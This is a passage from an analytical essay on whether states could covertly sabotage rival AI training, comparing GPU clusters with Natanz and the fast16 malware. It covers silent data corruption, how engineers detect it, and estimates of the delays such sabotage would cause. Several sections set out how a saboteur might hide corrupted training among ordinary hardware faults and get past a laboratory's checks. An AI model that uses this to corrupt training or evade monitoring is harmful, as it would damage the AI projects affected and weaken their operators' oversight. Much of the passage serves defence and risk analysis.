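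The software varies in a similar way. Nvidia's chips use the company's CUDA software, and Huawei's use a separate system called CANN. Most AI engineers work one level above this, in frameworks such as PyTorch. Anyone can download and read the code of these frameworks, which support several makes of chip and are more uniform than the hardware.

The American market may become more varied too. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported in November 2026 that smaller rivals' chips had begun winning customers before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. For now, a GPU cluster's chips and basic software are much more like a power station's equipment than like the secret machinery at Natanz, although two laboratories with identical chips run different private code on them.

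### Reconnaissance

A data centre for advanced AI is hard to hide. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory built a model of national AI power that includes estimates of the electricity, cooling water and floor space of eleven such sites in the United States and China. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that one of them, a site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts.

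The inspectors' reports gave foreign governments similar information about Natanz, but the attackers needed spies to learn which equipment it used. Much of that information about a GPU cluster is in published manuals. Thousands of engineers outside any one laboratory use the same chips and frameworks every day and discuss their faults in public. A state could train its specialists without spying on anybody. Slayton judged intelligence to be the attackers' largest cost at Natanz, so this is a big saving.

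Companies with closed models, whose weights they do not release, seldom say much about how they trained them. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* reports that Epoch AI's database of notable models gives the training hardware for only 38 percent of the closed ones. Some companies also use more than one make of chip. Amazon, for example, trained its Nova Pro model on both its own chips and Nvidia's.

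Natanz had a single, widely known purpose, but an outsider who knew the location of every large data centre might still not know which one mattered. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI. A company may also use the same chips to train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next.

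A saboteur who wanted to stay hidden would also have to know what the laboratory's engineers measure during a run and what would make them suspicious. Each AI laboratory chooses its own measurements and can add new ones at any time. Public documents are not enough to determine whether false results could get past a particular laboratory's checks.

Stolen information about an AI laboratory would also go out of date quickly. Iran kept the same model of centrifuge for years, but an AI laboratory's engineers change their training code all the time, so a stolen description of it may be wrong a few weeks later.

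The hardware changes more slowly, but still too fast for a long operation. Epoch AI finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, capacity would grow nearly 120 times in four years, about as long as Stuxnet took to prepare. The chips a saboteur studied at the start would by then provide less than 1 percent of the world's capacity.

That calculation overstates the problem, because new equipment has a lot in common with old. CUDA has lasted through many generations of chips, and engineers usually adapt their code rather than start again. A spy who kept access to a laboratory could also watch the changes as they happened, but would have to stay hidden throughout, which is riskier than stealing a set of plans once.

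### The test bed

Stuxnet's developers had to borrow or copy centrifuges, but AI chips are easy to obtain. Cloud companies rent them out by the hour. Even Huawei's chips can be obtained, since Epoch AI cites a teardown of the company's leading 2025 chip that identified who had made its parts. An attacker could easily test how code behaves on one processor, or on a few hundred.

A small test would reveal less about a GPU cluster than about Natanz. Natanz had about 50 cascades that worked largely independently, so a test on one, about 2 percent of the plant, could show most of what would happen in the others. In a training run, all the processors work on the same model and have to wait for one another's results, so a trial on 2 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster, or 2,000 chips, would not show how all 100,000 behave together. Epoch AI notes that when tens of thousands of chips train one model,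 communication takes up more of the time and the chips sit idle while they wait for data.

Rare faults are also hard to study on a small system. As an invented example, suppose a running chip develops a fault once every 100,000 weeks on average. Engineers would see the fault about once a week in a cluster of 100,000 chips, but only about once every two years on 1,000 rented chips. A fault that arises only when the network is carrying traffic between 100,000 chips might never appear on the smaller system.

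This matters more for covert sabotage than for an open attack, because covert damage has to pass for ordinary faults. A small test would be a poor guide to which faults are ordinary in a full-sized cluster. Code that did slight harm on 1,000 chips might do nothing on 100,000, or it might crash the run and prompt an investigation.

A full-sized copy of a 100,000-chip cluster would require about $4 billion in chips, based on Epoch AI's estimate of roughly $40,000 for one of Nvidia's recent top chips. That is twice the highest reported estimate of Stuxnet's cost, and it excludes the building, network and electricity.

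A government might instead borrow a cluster from one of its own companies. The United States is much better placed to do this than China. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent. American clusters would be useful for rehearsing an attack on Nvidia chips in China, but of little help against a Huawei cluster.

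Borrowing would also be hard to keep secret. The officials running Olympic Games hid their purpose by splitting up the tests, but attackers couldn't split up a test that requires 100,000 chips to run together. The company would have to stop using those chips for its own models, and many of its employees would want to know why. The rehearsal would be realistic only if the attackers also had a recent copy of the target's training code.

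### Target-specific code

Stuxnet's payload acted only when it found a combination of equipment that hardly existed outside Natanz. AI laboratories, by contrast, use many of the same chips, frameworks and other software. A flaw in one common component could expose many of them, so an attacker might not need to write new code for each target.

Shared software also helps defenders. Universities, companies and hobbyists read and test the same open code, and when one of them finds a flaw, a fix can reach the others within days. This kind of help is available for widely used AI software from the start, whereas Iran got free help from outside researchers only after they had discovered Stuxnet.

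An attacker who depended on a secret flaw in popular software with published code could lose it at any time, because someone unconnected to the operation could find the flaw and get it fixed. That makes it hard to prepare an attack years ahead and keep it in reserve, as MAIM would require. The flaw may stay usable for longer if nobody checks the code carefully or if the target doesn't install the fix.

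If American and Chinese companies use the same software, an agency that keeps a flaw secret in order to exploit it also leaves its own country's laboratories exposed to anyone else who finds it. This reason for restraint weakens for both governments as China moves to Huawei's chips and CANN software, because fewer flaws would then affect both sides.

Shared equipment also makes it harder to limit the damage. Stuxnet could recognise Natanz by its equipment, but the make of an AI chip doesn't show which laboratory is using it. Laboratories' training runs differ mostly in their private code and settings, which are the hardest details to learn and the quickest to change.

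AI laboratories rent much of their computing power from cloud companies that also serve other customers. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report on protecting US data centres from the American Security Project, a think tank, says that AI agents already manage complex tasks in emergency response, transport, banking and healthcare. An attacker who could not tell a rival's training run from a hospital's software would risk exposing the operation and causing a much wider crisis than the one the sabotage was meant to prevent.

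### Delivery

Most AI clusters have network connections, because the laboratories rent them from cloud companies and engineers work on them remotely. An attacker may therefore not need anyone to carry anything into the building. Of the four requirements, this one most clearly becomes easier to meet.

A network connection may save attackers less work than it seems to, though. Large cloud companies employ many more security specialists than Natanz did, and they can monitor the connection for unusual traffic. Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about lax security at AI laboratories, Lindsay's point that breaking in is the easier part of an attack still applies.

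Nate Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who testified at the same 2025 hearing as Zetter, gave an example of what monitoring can find. In 2022 the laboratory tested a new detection tool on the networks of companies in a federal monitoring programme and soon found Chinese-made security cameras contacting suspicious servers overseas. Most organisations in the programme had such cameras, some sold under other brands. Worryingly, nobody had noticed them before. The laboratory could find them only because they were on networks it could observe.

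Insiders remain a danger. American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insiders cause breaches five times as often as outsiders do. These surveys count incidents of every kind, so they do not show how often a foreign state recruits somebody inside a data centre. The organisation wants the US government to set minimum standards for physical security and cybersecurity at AI data centres, and to make these data centres the country's seventeenth official critical infrastructure sector.

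Some clusters may become isolated, as Natanz was. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence work, but the American Security Project reported in June 2026 that the standards for them had not yet appeared. A government that feared sabotage might also disconnect a cluster training its most advanced model from outside networks. An attacker would then again need an insider, an unwitting contractor or tampered equipment.

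Isolation would inconvenience the laboratory's engineers, who could not log in from home or download new software whenever they wanted, and would wait longer for security fixes. Everything they brought in would have to cross the air gap, as the contractors' portable computers did at Natanz. Companies in a close race might accept this only if they took the threat of sabotage seriously. MAIM's supporters want governments to take it seriously, and if they succeed, the most important projects may become harder to reach. Hendrycks and colleagues ask states not to fortify their data centres, but a rival would find a disconnected network much harder to detect than the construction of a bunker.

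### Cooling and power

The equipment in a data centre most like Natanz's is outside the computers. The American Security Project lists cooling, fire suppression, door access, water pumps and power distribution among the systems that run on industrial controls. Data centres depend more on these controls as they pack chips more tightly. According to Help Net Security, racks of AI chips draw between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling.

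Zetter told Congress that control systems used to be complex and proprietary, which made them hard for attackers to obtain and study. Their makers have since simplified and standardised them, making it easier to design an attack that works in many places. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told the same hearing that Stuxnet was useful against only one target, whereas Pipedream, a set of attack tools that researchers discovered in 2022, could affect equipment as varied as drone motors, water pumps and gas turbines. The American Security Project notes that data centres buy their cooling and power controls from a few suppliers.

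*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found standardisation less helpful to attackers. Although ten companies held 67 percent of the world market for factory automation in 2019, with Siemens alone holding 20 percent, engineers connect this equipment differently at almost every site. Even two factories making the same product for the same company may have very different control systems, because their floor plans, local rules and machines differ. Cary and Cebul call this a natural barrier to repeating an attack. In 2017, for example, attackers targeted a safety device at a plant in the Middle East. The same device was used at 18,000 other sites, but the attackers would have had to modify their malware before using it elsewhere.

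Pipedream came to light two years after the CSET study and suggests the barrier is now lower. But Lee said investigators found it before anyone had used it against a target, so nobody knows how much extra work each site would have needed. Data centres may also be more alike than factories. If a company builds several to the same design, an attacker who has studied one has a head start on the others.

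GPU clusters resemble Natanz much less in the effect an attack would have. Natanz's controllers ran the machines that made the product, whereas a data centre's controllers run only the equipment around the processors, such as cooling. If processors overheat, they automatically slow down or switch off. Engineers would soon notice that a training run had slowed or stopped, and once the cooling worked again they could resume it from a checkpoint with the model unharmed.

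The American Security Project says that a cooling failure can also damage or even destroy hardware, but a row of dead processors is hard to overlook. The chips also measure their own temperature, so the engineers, unlike the operators at Natanz, have readings that do not pass through the building's controllers.

Help Net Security lists attacks on cooling and power controls among the methods that leave less evidence of who acted than a physical strike does. That may be true, but covert sabotage also has to hide the attack itself. Interference with a data centre's cooling or power therefore looks more like the open cyberattacks on MAIM's ladder than like quiet degradation. The Maryland and Sandia model maps how an AI programme depends on power, water and chips but does not quantify the effects of disruption, so it cannot be used to estimate how much computing a rival would lose this way.

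### What machine learning changes

Attackers may also use AI themselves. Cary and Cebul looked at how machine learning might change destructive attacks on industrial control systems, so their findings apply to a data centre's cooling and power but not to its training software. They expected three changes:

- Attackers could train a software model of the target and rehearse on it.
- They could generate false sensor readings that were realistic enough to make a plant damage itself without setting off alarms.
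- They could deceive the machine-learning systems that defenders use to detect intruders, either by hiding an attack or by causing so many false alarms that the staff stopped paying attention.

The software model would be a cheap substitute for a test bed. Cary and Cebul describe researchers who modelled a water-treatment test facility from its stored operating records alone. The researchers found 27 attacks that made a simulated tank overflow, and further tests showed that the attacks also worked on the facility itself. But the facility had none of the separate mechanical protections that a working plant might have, such as a pressure-relief valve that has no network connection and opens at a set pressure whatever the computers are doing.

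Another reason to doubt that such a model could have replaced the replica centrifuges is that operating records mostly describe normal running. Stuxnet's developers could have learned a lot from them about the usual pressure in a cascade, but almost nothing about how a rotor behaves when uranium hexafluoride starts to solidify inside it. A learned model is most reliable for small departures from normal, so it would be more useful for planning slow, mild sabotage than for breaking equipment.

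The false readings also have to stay close enough to normal to avoid an alarm, which limits the harm they can do. The method Cary and Cebul describe works on one controller at a time. To affect a whole plant, the attackers would have to coordinate false readings at many controllers, and the messages between those controllers might look suspicious.

Cary and Cebul concluded that machine learning would "make the good attackers better" without doing much for weaker ones. An attacker would still have to get into the plant's network, steal the records, write code for unfamiliar equipment and put it in the right place. AI has become much better at programming since they wrote this in 2020, so writing the code is now less of an obstacle, but the other steps still require access and knowledge of the machinery. Even if their conclusion still holds, it is not very reassuring for a contest between the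 United States and China, because both have the skilled attackers who would benefit most.

Machine learning could help attackers interpret stolen data faster, but Cary and Cebul did not expect it to reduce how much data attackers had to collect. In past attacks on industrial systems, intruders stayed in the network for as long as seven months before acting. The study therefore recommends that operators closely guard their stored plant records and that the US government employ specialists to search industrial networks for intruders before they act.

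## Whether a training run could be corrupted without being noticed

At Natanz, operators saw normal readings while centrifuges broke, and they blamed the centrifuges. A saboteur of AI training would similarly have to corrupt a long calculation and leave the engineers blaming their own design, data or code. (Poisoning the training data is a different route to a bad model.) The makers of fast16, malware that Clark discussed under the heading "AI stuxnet", tried to corrupt calculations about explosions in a similar way in 2005, but outsiders did not work this out until 2026.

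### fast16

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade and Vitaly Kamluk of the security company SentinelOne described the malware in *fast16* (April 2026). The malware's makers compiled it on 30 August 2005. SentinelOne dates it to at least five years before Stuxnet, but that is right only if Stuxnet's history begins with its discovery in 2010. Stuxnet's control servers date from within about three months of fast16. Kim Zetter, in Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, argues that the two date from the same period and were possibly part of the same campaign.

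fast16 altered engineering programs as a computer loaded them, so that they seemed to run normally but gave wrong results. SentinelOne searched old software for code that fast16 would have recognised and found three likely targets: LS-DYNA, which simulates events such as car crashes; PKPM, a Chinese program for analysing structures; and MOHID, which models water. In May Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed LS-DYNA and added AUTODYN, a similar program. It found that fast16 ignored most work and interfered only with simulations of high explosives, almost certainly to disrupt the design of a nuclear weapon. Symantec's researchers told Zetter that there may have been one more target program, which they could not identify.

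The false results made the pressure inside a simulated uranium core look too low for a nuclear explosion. Engineers would have concluded that a design had failed when it might have worked, and kept changing it. Stuxnet, by contrast, hid real damage behind normal readings.

Because fast16 copied itself to other computers on the same network, an engineer who distrusted a result and repeated the calculation on one of them would probably have got the same wrong answer and trusted it more than before. SentinelOne notes that a check on a separate system would have defeated the sabotage. According to Symantec, the makers designed fast16 not to leave the local network. That kept it away from the outside researchers who eventually found Stuxnet.

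A physical test might also have exposed the false results. David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security thinks that by 2005 Iran's weapons research had shrunk to computer simulations, which would have left its engineers with nothing to check the simulations against. An AI laboratory is better placed to notice sabotage because its engineers can test the trained model.

### What is unknown about fast16's victims

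Nobody has publicly identified an organisation that fast16 infected. Albright told Zetter that the timing and the focus on uranium point to Iran, where engineers were using both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. He could not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, while Israeli and German agencies thought the work had resumed in 2005. If the Americans were right, there may have been few simulations for fast16 to corrupt.

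The evidence about its makers is also indirect. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked tools belonging to the US National Security Agency. The leak included a list of instructions for the agency's hackers on handling other people's software found on a target's computer. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on", which suggests that it belonged to the United States or an ally.

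Symantec could not establish how the people running the simulations reacted. The fast16 code has separate instructions for up to ten versions of the target programs, and its makers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. The engineers may have noticed that something was wrong, blamed the new version and gone back to the old one, and the attackers may then have added support for it. If so, the engineers noticed the problem without discovering that fast16 was the cause.

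Albright thinks that small enough changes would have looked ordinary to the engineers. Symantec is less sure, because fast16 changed some values but not related ones, and an expert might have noticed the inconsistency. Symantec says that fast16 probably delayed its target's work, but there is no outside record, like the inspectors' reports from Natanz, to check this against. fast16 is therefore good evidence that somebody thought this kind of sabotage was worth a great deal of effort, but not that it worked.

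*A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, treats SentinelOne's disclosure itself as a hostile act. Symantec's own examination of the code supports SentinelOne's main finding, whatever the motive for publishing it.

The malware was also hard to recognise, even for someone who had a copy. A sample reached a public scanning service in October 2017, and Guerrero-Saade found it there in 2019. According to Zetter Zero Day, he and Kamluk failed for years to work out its purpose, then did so with the help of AI. Engineers who suspect their software today have much better tools for examining it than Iran's engineers had in 2005.

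### Chips that make mistakes

No public record shows a state corrupting an AI training run, so the nearest evidence comes from accidental hardware faults. Some processors occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. A chip may leave the factory with the defect or develop it with age.

Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs.

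*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) gives a newer count from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, compared with one every two weeks based on Meta's figures. Better detection may explain the difference, since Meta counted only errors that interrupted training, while Lei and colleagues checked for errors as training ran.

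Most of the incidents at ByteDance set off none of the training software's usual alarms. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) argues that published figures understate the damage because the most harmful corruption goes uncounted. This is plausible but hard to test. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a case that supports it, in which developers found that a defective machine was corrupting a training run. The same machine had been used in earlier runs, where it caused only subtle symptoms.

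### What the errors do to a model

Engineers monitor a training run mainly by its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training data. The loss should fall gradually, and a sudden jump, called a spike, is a common sign of trouble.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn for making silent errors. They paired each machine with a healthy one doing exactly the same work. When they trained models from scratch, the loss was nearly identical on both machines, so an engineer watching only the loss would not have noticed that the weights were slowly drifting apart.

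This is less alarming than it sounds, because two models can have different weights and be equally good. Ma and colleagues also trained a finished model further on particular tasks. On one reading test, the version from the healthy machine scored 90.8 percent, and most versions from faulty machines scored between 89.8 and 90.8. Reordering the training data on the healthy machine gave 89.5, so chance mattered at least as much as most of the faults. But one faulty machine produced a model that scored zero, after a spike near the end of training.

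In that experiment, the errors were either too small to matter or large enough to be obvious. A saboteur would want to degrade the model enough to hold the laboratory back, but not enough to prompt an investigation.

Experiments on small models suggest that such an effect is possible. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) introduced errors into models with up to 1.3 billion weights, far more often than real chips make them. Many of the errors did no measurable harm, but in the harsher tests the models were about 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind healthy ones after 10,000 steps of training. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the model recovered from some large disturbances, while some errors that barely affected the loss at the time left it worse at the end of training.

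Whether engineers would notice a corrupted run depends on what they can compare it with. In Altenbernd and colleagues' smallest model, the errors raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61. That is only about 3 percent, but it is some 50 times the normal variation between healthy runs, which was about 0.002, so anyone with a healthy run for comparison would have noticed the increase immediately.

A laboratory training its largest model rarely has an uncorrupted run to compare it with, because it cannot afford to train the model twice. Its engineers can predict the training loss from smaller models, but only roughly. They would probably notice if a third of the training had been wasted, but they might well miss it if only a few percent had been, or put the difference down to a poor prediction.

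These experiments are an imperfect guide to a large cluster. Ma and colleagues ran each model entirely on one faulty machine, whereas a single bad chip among 10,000 does only a tiny part of the work. Averaging its output with the other chips' results shrinks a small error, but a large error can spoil the update for the whole cluster. Accidental errors are also random, and a saboteur who chose them could presumably do more harm with fewer. The studies are therefore better evidence of how engineers detect corruption than of the worst it could do.

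### How engineers find the cause

ByteDance's engineers usually blame their software first, because hardware faults are rare and cause the same symptoms as programming errors (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *SDCs in the Wild*). They can spend days or weeks looking for a bug that does not exist, and they tend to consider a faulty chip only after ruling out everything else.

In one case the loss spiked, and it spiked again when the engineers restarted training from the same checkpoint. The next two restarts ran normally. The engineers eventually made ten runs from that checkpoint, and at least six had spikes, at varying points in the training. A bug in the code would normally have caused a spike at the same point each time, so they suspected the hardware and took the affected machines out of service to look for a defective GPU. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025)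 also reports occasional sudden spikes, which the developers traced to one faulty GPU.

Standard hardware tests often miss these faults. Zheng and colleagues say the tests miss more than 60 percent of defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues estimate about 30 percent. Both teams worked at ByteDance, so the gap probably comes from differences in the tests or the faults rather than the chips. A defective GPU may fail only on particular data, and even then only some of the time. When Lei and colleagues trained the same small model 50 times on one faulty GPU, one run went visibly wrong.

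Testing chips on arrival is not enough either, because about 40 percent of the faults that Zheng and colleagues studied first appeared around a year after installation.

The most reliable method is to repeat the work. If engineers remove every source of randomness from a training run, healthy machines given the same input will produce exactly the same numbers. Zheng and colleagues had two groups of machines repeat the suspicious part of a run and traced the first difference between their results to one GPU. ByteDance has dealt with 40 incidents this way, and diagnosis now takes less than an hour instead of days.

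Other checks run during training and add fairly little overhead. Lei and colleagues' system slowed training by 0.86 percent, and Xia and colleagues' protection added between 1.65 and 6.76 percent overhead. Altenbernd and colleagues' method added about 1 percent. It repeated the last training step whenever it detected an unusually large change to the model, which brought the final loss back to that of a healthy run. The checks on the Laguna models also uncovered software bugs that would otherwise have caused a slow drift that was hard to explain.

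A laboratory that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can easily justify paying 1 percent more to protect it. But most of these methods are recent, and few companies have said whether they use anything similar.

### Plant operators and AI engineers

An AI laboratory that keeps its code, data and checkpoints has a great advantage over Natanz, because it can rerun a suspicious week of training and compare the new numbers exactly with the originals. Iran's engineers could not repeat a centrifuge's failure after its rotor had shattered.

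AI training also offers more independent ways to measure the result. The operators at Natanz depended largely on readings from the controllers that Stuxnet had infected, whereas AI engineers can copy the model to a computer outside the cluster and test it there. False readings during training would not improve the finished model's answers on those tests.

However, fast16 exposed a weakness in comparing machines, which is that they could all agree on the same wrong answer if someone had tampered with software they shared. Comparison works on worn-out chips because almost all the other machines are healthy. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports that each incident of silent corruption there typically involved only one faulty machine. To detect tampering with shared software, engineers would need to compare the cluster's results with those from machines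 that had never been connected to it, running a separately stored copy of the software. Relatively few machines would be enough, since they would have to repeat only a short part of the calculation, but somebody would first have to suspect the cluster's software.

Engineers may be slow to suspect sabotage, because a mediocre model has many innocent explanations. They may have chosen poor data, set the model to learn too quickly or made a mistake in the code. They also often change the code or data during a run. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 occasions in three months when ByteDance's engineers stopped a job to do this. If something goes wrong after a restart, the cause could be the new code or the machines.

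The same symptom can also have different causes. In one month, four of ByteDance's large training jobs produced NaN ("not a number") values. Wan and colleagues traced three of these failures to the infrastructure and one to the engineers' own code. In an earlier case, the team needed more than eight hours of testing to find the faulty GPUs. These cases support the argument by Hendrycks and colleagues that the unpredictability of training would help hide sabotage.

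AI engineers know more about sabotage than their predecessors did. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zetter that people in 2005 still mostly trusted their computers, so fast16's victims were unlikely to suspect the machines. Today everyone in the field has heard of Stuxnet, but they may not think of sabotage when a run goes wrong. ByteDance's engineers are familiar with silent corruption and still usually look for a software bug first. They would probably consider deliberate tampering even later.

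A laboratory that never repeats its calculations could plausibly be misled for months, especially if its model turned out only slightly worse than expected. If it routinely checked them against a trusted outside copy, it would be much harder to deceive than the operators at Natanz. Errors within the normal variation between runs are hard to notice but do little to hold the laboratory back. Larger errors would set it back more, but would also give the engineers a reason to return to an old checkpoint and find out what had happened.

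## How much delay sabotage could impose on an AI project

The delay depends on what the laboratory has to recover. After a crash, its engineers repeat the work done since the last checkpoint. After hidden corruption, they have to find the cause and go back to the last clean checkpoint, which may be weeks old. If an attack destroys the processors, they have to wait for new ones or borrow someone else's.

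### Crashes are routine

Large training runs crash so often that a few extra crashes would make almost no difference. Meta had 419 failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* calculates from this a rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 30 minutes, and a cluster of a million every three minutes.

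Engineers have to choose how often to save a checkpoint. If they save too often, they waste time copying, and if they save too rarely, they have to repeat more work after each failure. Let c be the time a save takes, t the time between saves and λ the number of failures per hour, with both times in hours. The share of time lost is then roughly:

c ÷ t + λt ÷ 2

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work repeated after failures, which on average come halfway between two checkpoints. The loss is smallest when t = √(2c ÷ λ). In Meta's case a save took about 2.5 seconds and λ was about 0.33, so the best interval was about four minutes and the loss about 2.1 percent.

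This leaves out the time needed to load the checkpoint and restart. Epoch AI estimates that this takes roughly five minutes, which adds 35 hours over 419 failures, or another 2.7 percent.

Larger clusters can limit these losses by keeping spare machines ready and by storing copies of each GPU's state in the memory of other GPUs, which is faster than writing to disk. Epoch AI calculates that 480 spare machines, less than half a percent of the total, would be enough for a million GPUs. But the calculation assumes that machines fail independently, and a saboteur might cause many to fail at once. A fire or power cut could also erase all the copies in memory, so only a checkpoint stored off-site protects against the loss of a whole site.

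### A 90-day run

Suppose a laboratory has a cluster the size of Meta's and expects a training run to take 90 days, including routine failures. Each extra crash would delay the run by about seven minutes, two to repeat lost work and five to restart. To delay the run by a month, an attacker would have to cause about 6,200 crashes, or about 50 a day on top of the usual eight, which the engineers would certainly investigate.

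Hidden corruption delays a project by the time between when the corruption starts and when it is discovered, plus the time needed for diagnosis. The table assumes corruption begins on day 30 and diagnosis takes five days. It also shows what happens if an attack destroys some or all of the hardware on day 45.

| Event | Delay | Run ends on |
|---|---|---|
| One visible crash | 7 minutes | Day 90 |
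| Corruption, found on day 31 | 6 days | Day 96 |
| Corruption, found on day 60 | 35 days | Day 125 |
| Corruption, found on day 90 | 65 days | Day 155 |
| Half the GPUs destroyed and not replaced | 45 days | Day 135 |
| All the GPUs destroyed and replaced after 180 days | 180 days | Day 270 |
| The same, with no checkpoint stored elsewhere | 225 days | Day 315 |

The same corruption delays the project by six days or 65, depending on when the engineers find it. Diagnosis can take much less than five days, as it now does at ByteDance, so most of the delay would come from the time before anybody suspected a problem.

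The example also assumes that the laboratory still has its checkpoint from day 30. If it had kept only the past week's checkpoints and found the corruption on day 60, it would have to restart from the beginning and would lose 65 days instead of 35. Keeping old checkpoints is cheap. By Epoch AI's formula, the full training state of a model with 405 billion weights takes up about five terabytes, so 90 daily copies would fit on about two dozen large hard disks.

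One episode of hidden corruption can therefore set a laboratory back by little more than the length of the run. The setback could be larger if the laboratory trained the next model on the same corrupted system, or if it never noticed the corruption and built on the bad model. In the second case the run would finish on time but produce a worse model than it should have. A model as far behind as those in Altenbernd and colleagues' harsher experiments would in effect have lost about a third of its training, or 30 days of this run.

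Delaying one run does not necessarily delay the whole laboratory by the same amount, because its researchers can keep testing ideas on other machines. Repeating the run does, however, occupy GPUs they had planned to use for something else.

### The 2026 attacks on data centres

The bottom rows of the table depend on how quickly a company can replace a cluster. Drone attacks in 2026 provide some evidence of how long that takes. In March, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that the attacks also disrupted the power supply and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage.

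Six months later, AWS gave up on recovering data stored only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* adds that the company gave no timeline for recovery. But most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

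In October, Ukraine attacked three of the six main data centres of Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, in four days. Yandex had regularly practised shutting down one data centre and moving its work to the others. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* reports that Yandex's cloud service nevertheless went into emergency mode after the third attack, which an analyst took to mean that Yandex had run out of spare capacity. The drills had prepared Yandex to lose one data centre, much as Epoch AI's calculation assumes that failures are independent.

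Yandex restored its services much faster than its hardware. Search, mail and maps were coming back within days, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). A month after the attacks, the company had restored access to 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that the rest was lost because the equipment was badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. Replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to an industry source cited in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

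A training run with a checkpoint stored elsewhere would have survived these attacks, but it could have resumed only at a site with enough free GPUs, which are unusually hard to find in Russia. Yandex's three supercomputers were in the data centres that Ukraine struck. They used Nvidia A100 chips, which the Council on Foreign Relations says Russia cannot easily replace.

An American company could buy chips more easily, but it might have to wait for other equipment. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) warns that even small shortages of copper or transformer steel can delay a new data centre by years. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a claim that a $20,000 attack could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Outsiders cannot check this claim because the report behind it redacts the details. The report also suggests that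 China could prolong the outage by withholding replacement parts, which is plausible for equipment that American companies buy from China.

#### Why use drones instead of code?

A state that is already at war has good reasons to choose drones over a cyberattack. A data centre is large and cannot move, and the attacker doesn't need to know what software it runs. The damage lasts for months even though everybody knows the cause, whereas engineers who discover a cyberattack can often clean the machines and start again.

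Neither Iran nor Ukraine needed to hide what it was doing, and an open attack spares the attacker the work of concealment. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that Kyiv called its attacks a response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Russia had mockingly described those strikes as a "mandatory digital detox".

The United States and China are not at war, and a drone attack on either's territory could start a war between nuclear powers. The attacks of 2026 are good evidence of how long data centres take to recover, but they don't show that a state would attack a data centre to slow a rival's AI. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Ukraine's attacks to have minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia was already far behind.

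### Destroying a country's computing power

A 2026 model estimates how long the United States or China would be delayed if a rival destroyed its computing power on a much larger scale. The model combines forecasts of each country's computing capacity with a target for "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so in the model an attack also slows software progress.

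The model covers three levels of attack:

- **Minimal:** the attacker destroys 50 to 90 percent of current computing power by hitting the largest data centres, or attacks only the supply chain for advanced chips.
- **Medium:** the attacker does both.
- **Maximal:** the attacker destroys 90 percent of current computing power and then 90 percent of whatever the country adds each month, while also attacking the supply chain.

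Attacks on data centres alone cause little delay. Attacks on the supply chain can cause nearly ten times as much, but mainly if they come early, before the country has installed the chips it needs. Doing both makes the effect last longer without greatly increasing its peak. Even the maximal attack, which works best, delays superintelligence by no more than three years if it comes in the last year of development. The model's author roughly estimates an overall delay of one to five years and concludes that attacks on computing power can delay a determined state but not stop it.

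#### How new chips make up for lost ones

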